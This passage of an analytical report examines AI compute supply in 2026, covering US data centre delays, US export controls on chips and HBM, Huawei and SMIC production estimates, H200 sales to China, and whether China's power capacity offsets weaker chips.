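| Nebius, New Jersey | Late suppliers and slow installation of cooling by a developer new to the US | First 50 megawatts took 10 to 11 months instead of 4 | No |
| Core Scientific, Denton, Texas | Permits, weather and a redesign for Nvidia's GB200 racks | Delivery slipped past the end of 2025 | Probably not |
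| Oracle, Wisconsin, 1.3 gigawatts | The approval process for transmission lines had to restart | Full power in October 2028 at the earliest, perhaps spring 2029 | Yes, if lines could deliver it |
| Oracle, New Mexico (Project Jupiter) | Gas pipeline and air permits | SemiAnalysis expected 2029, while Oracle promised the first half of 2027 | Yes, but the grid was never the plan |

李 describes the Wisconsin delay. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe the other three and attribute most delays to inexperienced developers. 华尔街见闻 cites BloombergNEF's finding that companies building their first data centre account for almost half of the capacity in the American pipeline. Experienced companies order transformers and switchgear before they start to build, buy land in several places, and assemble parts of the data centre in factories to save labour. They also buy from Chinese manufacturers, although few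 admit it.

The effect of local opposition is harder to assess. Knuhtsen and colleagues argued in June that bans mostly affect places where nobody was building. By April, at least 12 states had bills to pause construction, but the four Indiana counties that enacted a pause had no data centres, and the Maine governor vetoed a statewide ban in a state with less than 5 megawatts planned. Their argument has looked weaker since August, when Texas, where many of the largest campuses are planned, paused approvals. CNA reports that Goldman Sachs expects political opposition to have little effect in the near term, while Morgan Stanley counts it among the serious obstacles.

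A data center that is delayed by a shortage of money can appear to be delayed by a shortage of power. Kress said in November that many AI developers and smaller cloud companies were growing faster than their finances could support. Nvidia's $32 billion of commitments to such cloud companies depend on the companies raising money and installing the equipment on time. Their customers may also leave if they are late. Nscale, a London company with a $44.6 billion contract to supply Anthropic with compute, disclosed that Anthropic could end the contract without liability if Nscale missed its delivery dates. A developer with weak credit may also be unable to post the deposit a utility demands, and so fail to get electricity that the utility would have sold to Microsoft.

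## How many AI chips China can make or buy

Chinese companies cannot get enough good chips. They can buy accelerators designed in China, import the foreign ones that the American and Chinese governments both allow, smuggle others, or rent chips in data centres abroad. American export controls limit all four. Beijing restricts imports too, because it wants Chinese companies to buy from Chinese chipmakers.

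### What the United States restricts

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking machines in October 2022. A year later it added more machines and less powerful chips, and tightened the rules for other countries through which goods might reach China, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes. Controls on HBM followed in December 2024. The table starts with the control that holds back Chinese chip production most:

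| Restricted item | Effect on China's supply | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | Limits how many accelerators Chinese companies can finish | Sales banned, but some smuggling continues |
| EUV machines and other advanced chipmaking tools | Limits how much computing each die can do, and slows new factories | ASML sells no EUV machines to China but still sells it many older ones |
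| Advanced accelerators | Limits imports | Blackwell and Rubin banned; H200 allowed case by case, but Nvidia has stopped shipping it |
| Accelerators rented abroad | Limits use of chips outside China | New licence rule for more than about 750 H100s |

The Trump administration has kept most of these controls. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that controls based on national security were not open to negotiation in September's trade talks, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026).

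### How SMIC makes dies without EUV

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, prints Huawei's Ascend dies with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, splitting the finest patterns among several masks. Each extra exposure takes machine time and must line up with the previous ones, so SMIC finishes fewer wafers and more of the dies fail.

SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the version of N3 that TSMC uses for Rubin. Epoch AI expects that SMIC won't be able to get past five-nanometre-class chips before the end of the decade. SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from blank wafer to packaged chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

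A large die is more likely than a small one to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of dies that work is:

working share = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would. The same defect rate gives these shares for Ascend dies:

| Die | Area | Share that works |
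|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% (assumed) |
| Ascend 950, the main chip of 2026 (two dies) | about 400 mm² | 35% |
| Ascend 910C, the main chip of 2025 (two dies) | about 665 mm² | 18% |

Epoch AI thinks Huawei moved to smaller dies because this would double the usable silicon from each wafer. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, whereas the 950 depends much more on SMIC. As a result, the 950 is slower, running 8-bit calculations at about half the speed of an H100, compared with roughly 80% for the 910C. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports the same decline in Huawei's published plans.

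Even with poor yields, SMIC can make enough Ascend dies for 2026. A wafer fits about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. If 35% of them work, each wafer provides about 50 good dies, enough for 25 accelerators at two dies each. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which would take about 43,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC's advanced capacity will reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, so SMIC could make the whole year's dies in less than a month. If only 10% of the dies worked, it would take two and a half months.

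Huawei's AI chips compete for those wafers with its own phone chips and with other designers' chips. Cambricon, a rival designer, is aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026 and competes with Huawei for both wafers and HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. But Huawei is building its own factories, which could soon match SMIC's capacity, according to The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*.

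### Why memory limits Huawei's output

Huawei has so far depended on HBM that Chinese companies bought before the ban. Epoch AI puts the stockpile at about 13 million stacks, while SemiAnalysis estimated 11.4 million from Samsung, according to Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report*. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei had used most of its HBM by the end of 2025 and will use the rest in 2026. Huawei also got around the controls on TSMC in 2024 by buying about $500 million of seven-nanometre wafers through another company.

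The replacement has to come mainly from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, which has only just begun to make HBM in quantity. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will be starting 30,000 a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. CXMT's HBM is about two generations behind the best, and its stacks probably have eight dies rather than twelve.

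Because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce, Huawei designed two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same logic dies. The 950PR is for processing the user's text, which takes a lot of calculation but relatively little memory traffic, and it probably uses a cheaper, slower memory that CXMT already makes in volume. The 950DT is for writing the answer, where memory speed matters most, so it gets the HBM and has two and a half times the 950PR's memory bandwidth.

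Epoch AI builds its 2026 estimate from the memory available for each type of chip. The last column converts the chips to H100-equivalents:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
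| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | about 880,000 |

The total is up from about 530,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, but is less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. The least certain part of the total is smuggled HBM. Epoch AI infers it from unusual jumps in two Samsung distributors' revenue and calls it highly speculative. Without the smuggled HBM, the total would still be above 700,000.

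### Why estimates of Chinese output differ

Some estimates count logic dies and others count finished chips. SemiAnalysis calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else. That figure is an upper limit on Huawei's output, and the dies still need memory to become accelerators.

CXMT is expanding so quickly that multiplying its monthly capacity at the end of 2026 by twelve would greatly overstate its output for the year. Most of that capacity arrives late in the year, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip. Epoch AI says that accounting for both effects cuts its estimate of Huawei's 2026 chip output from domestic HBM by a factor of four.

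The comparison also depends on the unit. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its 2028 output would be 1% of Nvidia's in calculating speed and 3.2% in memory bandwidth. Neither measure accounts for software, and Huawei's is much less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

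Market shares can make the Chinese industry look stronger than it is. TrendForce forecasts that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, up from about two-thirds in 2025, according to The Korea Times. That share would rise even if Chinese output did not grow, as long as imports fell.

### How the limiting input changes the forecast for 2027 and 2028

Epoch AI assumes that HBM will limit Huawei through 2028. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would grow from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to around a million in 2028. If CXMT expands steadily between SemiAnalysis's year-end figures, Huawei would make roughly 400,000 in 2027. Another 750,000 chips with slower memory would bring the 2027 total to about 780,000 H100-equivalents, slightly less than the 2026 total, which includes chips made with stockpiled HBM. Huawei's output could stall in 2027 because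 the stockpile will be gone before CXMT can make enough HBM to replace it.

If Huawei found more HBM, logic wafers would become the limit much sooner than SemiAnalysis's ceiling suggests. The last two rows assume that SMIC has the 80,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis expects in 2027 and gets 25 Ascend 950s from each:

| Situation in 2028 | Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| HBM from Chinese makers only | about 1 million |
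| Smuggled HBM equal to ten times the Chinese supply | about 11 million |
| Plenty of HBM, a quarter of SMIC's advanced wafers | about 3 million |
| Plenty of HBM, all of SMIC's advanced wafers | about 12 million |

Epoch AI calls the smuggling scenario implausible because it would take over $40 billion of HBM. It is also implausible because it would use nearly all of SMIC's advanced wafers. A realistic forecast with plentiful memory is probably closer to 3 million, although better yields or Huawei's own factories would raise it. Nvidia's output in 2028 would be close to 100 million.

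A shortage of tools affects China's production of both logic chips and HBM. Patel says China relies on ASML's DUV machines for all its seven-nanometre capacity. The United States also restricts exports of some of the machines that make the vertical connections inside an HBM stack.

The ban on EUV will matter more as the memory shortage eases. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's chips go from providing 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's to providing 9 times as much. Even if Huawei had twice as much HBM in 2028, it would still be far behind because its dies provide so much less computing per gigabyte.

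### H200 sales and Beijing's limits

Nvidia's H200 is as fast as the H100 on 8-bit calculations but has more and faster memory. It could add more to China's computing capacity than anything else Chinese companies might legally import, and it suits model training better than Chinese chips do. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. The rule that followed in January 2026 set several conditions, listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026):

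- Sales to China cannot reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number shipped to American customers for use at home.
- An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips.
- The chips pass through the United States, which collects a 25% tariff.

Beijing was already discouraging imports. In September 2025 it ordered companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for China (The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*). After Trump's announcement, Chinese officials considered letting companies buy H200s only if they also bought a set proportion of Chinese chips (Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025)).

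By March 2026, regulatory uncertainty had stalled H200 sales to China, and Nvidia moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to Rubin, a chip with confirmed American orders. In May, Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. The companies had held off buying because of guidance from Beijing, which reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in chips that pass through American territory.

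In July, Beijing was reportedly willing to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training only, and wanted companies to use Chinese chips to run their models. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The chips in Hong Kong equal about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year, and Beijing's refusal to admit them is keeping them out of Chinese data centres.

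On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter (CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*). At Huang's earlier figure of $25,000 a chip, those sales would come to about 96,000 chips, so the stock in Hong Kong either took several quarters to build up or is mostly unsold. Colette Kress did not say why Nvidia stopped. The halt may have little effect at first because Beijing was already refusing most deliveries.

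Chinese companies have also ordered less powerful chips that need no special permission. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion, mainly to run models. Nvidia may deliver only 5% to 10% of them, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. That would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards. Even if each card matched Huawei's 950PR, together they would add at most 150,000 H100-equivalents.

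### Smuggling and renting abroad

Grey-market prices show how badly Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips. CNA reports that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China by the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. In a review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers, Reuters found universities, data-centre companies and organisations linked to the military trying to buy H200s through unofficial channels (Business Day, *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips*, 2025).

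Nobody has a good count of smuggled chips for 2026. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) suggesting that their developers had trained them on Blackwell chips. But the patterns can't show whether those chips were in China illegally or in a rented data centre in Malaysia.

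Renting AI chips was easier for Chinese companies than buying them, because American rules restricted sales to these companies but did not clearly cover renting time on chips elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, had advised that they did not cover providing computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers (National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026)).

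On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule to stop this. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip speed. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil also need licences, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. Operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

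The limit applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones, so Chinese companies may still be able to rent small amounts of computing power from many separate operators. That would help them run models but not train large ones. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

The investment bank Jefferies thinks the rental rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). A complete gigawatt of compute costs about $50 billion, only part of which goes to Nvidia, so the lost sales would amount to roughly a gigawatt or more. At 850,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt, that is comparable to Huawei's entire 2026 output. Some of the lost sales could be to non-Chinese customers in Southeast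 Asia, but Chinese companies may still lose more computing capacity from the rule than from Nvidia's decision to stop selling H200s.

### What China has at the end of 2026

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI compute, which puts output from all Chinese designers at around 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Licensed H200s probably added well under 100,000 in China, and smuggled chips added more. China started the year with about 2 million H100-equivalents, so its stock grew by at least half. Most of that growth came from chips that depended partly on foreign memory China can no longer legally buy.

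How many AI chips China can get in 2027 depends heavily on the US and Chinese governments. Trump suggested before meeting Xi Jinping on 19 November that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Beijing has threatened countermeasures against the rental rule, and its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire at the end of November (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*).

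### Whether exports cost American companies chips

CNAS argues that while chips are scarce, every chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies. The H200 competes with newer chips for TSMC wafers, HBM and packaging. Nvidia's move from H200s to Rubin in March is an example of this trade-off. CNAS also doubts that any exporter can honestly certify, as the January rule requires, that its sales to China do not reduce American supply.

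Selling chips to China does leave fewer for American buyers, but not one for one. The H200 doesn't use TSMC's N3 process, where wafers are scarcest, and it provides far less computing than a Rubin. All 600,000 chips in Hong Kong amount to less than 3% of the compute Nvidia will ship in 2026. They would matter much more to China than to the United States, which is a stronger argument for CNAS's position than the lost supply to American buyers. Kress said that the rental rule would not reduce Nvidia's revenue because other customers were waiting. That supports the claim that chips are interchangeable between buyers, though she was also reassuring investors.

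David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China by arguing that these "lagging" chips could take market share from Huawei (Eastland, 2025, *China rejecting Nvidia's H200 chips, pushing for self-reliance*). Nvidia said that export controls had strengthened its foreign competitors. Within days of Trump announcing the plan, Sacks admitted that it might fail because Beijing was rejecting the chips to protect Huawei. China was also considering up to $70 billion in new support for its chip industry.

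H200 sales would probably do little to slow Huawei in the next two years, because a memory shortage limits how many Ascend chips it can make, and Chinese companies would buy all of them even if they also had H200s. The better argument for selling is that Chinese developers with plenty of H200s would have less reason to help improve Huawei's software. Epoch AI points out that developers forced to use Ascend chips find their faults and help Huawei fix them, as American developers did for Nvidia. But Beijing's July plan, which would allow H200s for training while companies ran their models on Chinese chips, was designed to preserve much of the demand for Chinese chips.

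### When China could match output elsewhere

Epoch AI thinks Huawei is unlikely to catch Nvidia by 2030. In an optimistic scenario, Chinese memory makers have 18 times as much HBM wafer capacity at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That is less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. At the yields assumed above, making that many would also take more advanced wafers than SMIC is expected to have in 2027, so SMIC would have to expand.

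In the long term, Huawei intends to stack logic dies, a method it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips and plans to use the method in an Ascend chip in 2030. Yield is the main difficulty because both dies in a stack have to work. If 70% of small phone dies work, about half of all pairs would work, but only about 1% of pairs of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Nvidia is expected to stack denser dies in 2028.

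CFR also expects the best American chips to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027, up from about five times when it wrote, and argues that the controls should stay.

Patel is more optimistic about China in the longer term. He is sure that China will make its own DUV machines by 2030, perhaps 100 a year compared with the hundreds that ASML makes. He also expects it to have working EUV machines by then, but not many. ASML took five to seven years to go from working EUV machines to mass production, and the same delay would put Chinese mass production between 2035 and 2037.

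Patel thinks whether China catches up depends on how quickly AI pays off. If AI revenue keeps growing fast, American companies can finance far more computing capacity than Chinese ones, and the gap widens. If returns disappoint, American investment slows while China keeps building its own complete supply chain, and China could eventually produce more than the United States and its allies. He declined to name a year, saying estimates as far out as 2035 have very large errors.

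## Whether China's electricity can make up for weaker chips

A less efficient chip can do the same work as a better one if it gets more electricity, and China adds far more generating capacity each year than the United States does. Some analysts conclude that Chinese companies can get around the export controls by running larger numbers of weaker chips. To do that, they need enough of those chips and spare power where data centres can use it.

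### How much capacity China adds

Reports give two figures for yearly growth in China's nameplate generating capacity, 429 and 543 gigawatts, but disagree about the years. AFP reported from National Energy Administration (NEA) data that China added 543 gigawatts in 2025, while Switchgear Magazine (2026) put the same figure in 2024. AFP was right, based on the NEA's totals. Capacity reached 3,890 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up 16.1% from a year earlier, according to etnet's *《神州能源》能源局：去年末全國累計發電裝機容量同比增16%* (2026). That implies about 3,350 gigawatts at the end of 2024, and so growth of about 540 gigawatts in 2025.

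China added the 429 gigawatts in 2024. Ma's *AI’s Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently* contains a translated article from November 2025 that gives this figure for "last year", although the summary above it says 2023. Growth rates support the later date. China's State Council says that wind and solar additions rose 22% in 2025, which implies about 356 gigawatts in 2024. Coal and gas additions rose 75% to 93 gigawatts, which implies 53 in 2024. Those add up to 409 gigawatts, leaving about 20 for hydropower, nuclear and other sources. The sum also rules out the 370 gigawatts that the University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* gives for 2024.

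| Period | Nameplate capacity added in China (GW) | Total at the end (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 429 | 3,350 |
| 2025 | 543 | 3,890 |
| January to October 2026 | about 270 | 4,160 |

The October total comes from Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). Growth has slowed from the same ten months of 2025, when China added about 400 gigawatts. The China Electricity Council, the power industry's association, forecast that China would add more than 400 gigawatts in all of 2026. To reach 400, China would need to add about 130 in November and December, slightly less than it added in those months of 2025.

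The United States added 51 gigawatts in 2024, according to the translated article, and SemiAnalysis's forecasts for gas, solar and batteries total about 50 gigawatts for 2026. China's nameplate additions are therefore about eight times as large in both years. The ratio was probably higher in 2025, when China's additions set a record.

### Discounting solar and wind

Most of China's new capacity is solar and wind. Applying PJM's ratings to both countries discounts their plants in the same way. The American columns use SemiAnalysis's forecasts for gas and solar, with wind at its 2024 level:

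| Type of plant | PJM's rating | China 2025, nameplate (GW) | China 2025, accredited (GW) | US 2026, nameplate (GW) | US 2026, accredited (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 13% | 315 | 41 | 20 | 2.6 |
| Wind | 34% | 119 | 40 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Coal and gas | 84% and 78% | 93 | 78 | 10 | 7.8 |
| Total | | 527 | about 160 | 35 | about 12 |

The discount removes about 70% of China's capacity and 65% of America's, so China's lead shrinks only from 15 times to 13. The lead stays large because China also builds many coal plants. I have assumed that all of China's new fuel-burning capacity is coal.

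The China Electricity Council was more cautious and expected the 400 gigawatts that China would add in 2026 to provide only about 100 gigawatts of effective capacity (廖, 2026, *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告*). Applying PJM's ratings to the plants that China added between January and October gives about the same figure. If the United States adds about 15 gigawatts of accredited capacity a year, as SemiAnalysis estimates, China is adding closer to seven times as much dependable power.

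China's other electricity users will take much of the 100 gigawatts. Peak demand in summer 2026 was 50 gigawatts higher than the year before, according to ITHome's *截至 10 月底，我国累计发电装机容量同比增长 10.9%*. The government expects the winter peak to be about 90 gigawatts higher than the last one, according to ITHome's *国家发改委：预计今年供暖季全国最高用电负荷将达 15.2 亿千瓦左右*. China is therefore gaining 10 to 50 gigawatts of spare capacity a year, depending on the season, while American spare capacity is close to zero.

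### How much spare capacity China may have in 2030

Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 gigawatts of spare power capacity by 2030, three times what it expects all the world's data centres to need (Murtaugh, 2025, *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US*). Murtaugh does not explain how the bank calculated this figure, but it is probably dependable capacity minus peak demand, because the bank's analysts refer to "effective" spare capacity when they discuss the United States.

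On that reading, data centres could not use all 400 gigawatts, because a grid needs reserves. China's summer peak was 1,557 gigawatts in 2026. If it grows by 50 to 90 gigawatts a year, it will reach about 1,760 to 1,920 gigawatts in 2030. American grids typically aim for reserves of at least 15%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030* (2026). A 15% reserve in China would take 260 to 290 gigawatts and leave 110 to 140 for new users.

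The Chinese government wants dependable supply in 2030 to exceed peak demand by at least 10%, according to Yicai's *国家能源局：“十五五”时期，我国用电需预计年均增量将达到6000亿度左右* (2026). That margin would be 175 to 190 gigawatts, less than half of Goldman's figure, but it is a minimum rather than a forecast.

Quartz's *Experts warn U.S. grid limits could hand AI advantage to China* reports a much larger claim by David Fishman, an energy analyst, that China keeps reserve margins of 80% to 100%, against about 15% in the United States. His claim is hard to reconcile with the NEA's figures. China's plants other than wind and solar have a total capacity of about 2,120 gigawatts, only 36% more than the summer peak even if they all ran at once. Counting wind and solar at PJM's ratings would raise the margin to 63%.

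Even by the cautious figures, China is adding enough generating capacity for a lot of computing. The NEA expects all Chinese computing, not just AI, to use 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, with use growing by more than 100 terawatt-hours a year until then, according to 孙 and 杨 (2026), in *“十五五”全国算力用电量预计年均新增1000亿千瓦时以上*. An extra 100 terawatt-hours a year is about 11 gigawatts running constantly, or a ninth of the effective capacity that China adds each year.

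Other forecasts for 2030 differ widely. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects 774 terawatt-hours (Business Standard's *China's data centres to consume more power than South Korea by 2030* (2026)). *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* (Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues) forecasts 289 terawatt-hours, but it counts only projects that companies have already announced.

### Western supply and eastern users

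Much of China's cheap renewable power is in the west and north, far from the large coastal cities. Inner Mongolia, Yunnan, Shanxi, Xinjiang and Sichuan each sent a net total of more than 100 terawatt-hours to other provinces in 2025. The grid moved 998 terawatt-hours between regions (丁, 孙 and 杨, 2026, *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%*), about a tenth of the country's consumption.

China also builds transmission lines quickly. It added about 47,500 kilometres of high-voltage line in 2025, while the United States built 888 miles (about 1,400 kilometres) in 2024, according to Asia Times. The two counts may not cover the same voltages. Despite this construction, the China Electricity Council expected supply to be tight in parts of the south-west, centre and east in summer 2026, and imports from other provinces to cover most of the shortage.

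Grid operators sometimes have to turn away wind and solar power because lines are full or nobody needs it, which is called curtailment. The NEA projected that China would use more than 94% of its available wind and solar power in 2025, according to CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body. Wind and solar supplied 22% of the 10,600 terawatt-hours generated that year, so the projection implies that at most about 150 terawatt-hours were curtailed. That is enough energy to run 17 gigawatts of data centres all year, but the surplus comes in sunny or windy hours, and a data centre would need batteries or another source at other times.

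At night that source is usually coal. Plants that burn fuel, mostly coal, had a capacity of just over 1,500 gigawatts at the end of 2025 (Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026)) and provide about half of the table's accredited capacity for 2025. The power supply therefore depends on coal mines. According to a headline listed by Yicai, an accident at a mine in Shanxi in May reduced national coal output in the third quarter. Power plants still held enough coal for 36 days at the end of October.

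Since 2022, a government programme called "East Data, West Compute" has encouraged companies to put data centres near the western power plants. Companies can train models far from their users, but services that must answer quickly work better near the coast. Electricity in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia costs industrial users about 30% less than on the coast. Subsidies for data centres that use Chinese chips bring the price below 0.4 yuan (5.6 cents) per kilowatt-hour, compared with an American industrial average of 9.1 cents.

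Data centres at Gui'an in Guizhou, one of the main western sites, used 3.37 terawatt-hours in the first ten months of 2026, 41% more than a year earlier, according to ITHome's *我国前 10 月全社会用电量同比增长 3.7%*. That is an average of about 460 megawatts, less than many single American campuses plan to use.

The western sites have room for more chips than they hold. *The Mirror Scarcity* argues that a large Chinese cloud company could build a 100-megawatt training campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, within a year but could not fill it with accelerators. National figures are consistent with this. Selvaraju and colleagues count 32 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2025, and their consumption figures imply an average draw of at most about half that. Data centres never run at full capacity all year, so the gap doesn't prove that halls are empty, but it suggests that Chinese companies are not short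 of buildings or power.

### Compute per watt

Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384, which appeared in 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910C accelerators. It provides about 1.7 times the compute of Nvidia's GB200 rack but uses 3.9 times the power, so each calculation takes about 2.3 times as much energy (1.87 picojoules instead of 0.81). This comparison ignores memory and bandwidth.

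China's cheaper electricity makes up for part of the difference. Electricity costs 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour in China and 9.1 cents in the United States, but the electricity needed for the same amount of computing still costs about 1.4 times as much in China. The translated article in Ma's post says 140% more, but its own figures work out to 40% more.

Huawei later presented two larger systems, the Atlas 950 and Atlas 960, but did not publish their efficiency. The Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100, so it would have to draw only 240 watts to match Blackwell's 480 watts per H100-equivalent. If it drew 600 watts, somewhat less than an H100 draws, it would need 2.5 times as much power as Blackwell for the same compute.

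Nvidia has also moved on to Rubin. If the efficiency of Nvidia's systems kept improving by the average of 40% a year, a system two years newer than the GB200 would do twice as much computing per watt, and CloudMatrix's disadvantage would grow from 2.3 times to 4.5. At the slower pace between the H100 and Blackwell, it would grow to 3.3. Huawei's newer systems have presumably improved too, but a factor of 2.5 probably understates Huawei's disadvantage against Rubin.

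### The power needed to replace a million H100s

A million H100-equivalents of Blackwell GPUs need about 1.2 gigawatts. Chips that use 2.5 times the power per unit of compute would need 2.9 gigawatts to provide the same compute. The extra 1.8 gigawatts is 0.3% of the nameplate capacity that China added in 2025, or about a week's worth of the effective capacity it adds now. At the subsidised western price, the extra electricity would cost about $0.9 billion a year, which is small compared with the roughly $50 billion cost of a complete gigawatt of American compute.

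More power does not produce more chips, though. A million H100-equivalents would take two million Ascend 950s, which would need about 80,000 of SMIC's advanced wafers at the yields assumed earlier. The chips also need memory, and *The Mirror Scarcity* estimates that CXMT made only enough HBM in 2025 for about 250,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 200,000 H100-equivalents. If China connected another ten gigawatts of sites without more memory, it would have no chips to put in them.

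Operators can also run each chip faster by giving it more power. The gain is limited because power use rises faster than speed, and because the memory gets no faster. A chip that already waits for data would spend more of its time waiting.

### Using many more chips from older processes

CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"* argues instead that power, not chips, now limits how quickly new AI compute can start running. It says that if China builds its own chips, even inefficient ones, companies can train models on larger clusters of them. Export controls would then change from "hard stops" into "cost taxes", which make training more expensive but don't prevent it.

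The cost part of the argument holds up, since the extra electricity is cheap. But the argument assumes that factories can make the additional chips. The table shows how much power larger outputs would need at 2.5 times Blackwell's power per unit of compute, which allows about 340,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt:

| Chinese output in a year | H100-equivalents | Power needed (GW) | Share of 100 GW of effective additions |
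|---|---|---|---|
| All Chinese designers in 2026 | 1.1 million | 3 | 3% |
| Huawei in 2028, with plenty of HBM and a quarter of SMIC's advanced wafers | 3 million | 9 | 9% |
| Huawei in 2028, with plenty of HBM and all of those wafers | 12 million | 35 | 35% |
| Enough to match what the United States adds in 2026 | 17 million | 50 | 50% |

The last row uses Patel's estimate that the United States will add about 20 gigawatts of compute in 2026. Matching that would take 34 million Ascend 950s, made from about 1.4 million wafers. SMIC would have to start about 113,000 advanced wafers a month for AI alone, nearly twice the total advanced capacity of 60,000 a month that SemiAnalysis expects it to have in 2026. The memory shortfall is larger. Chinese makers can supply HBM for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, less than 1% of the number required.

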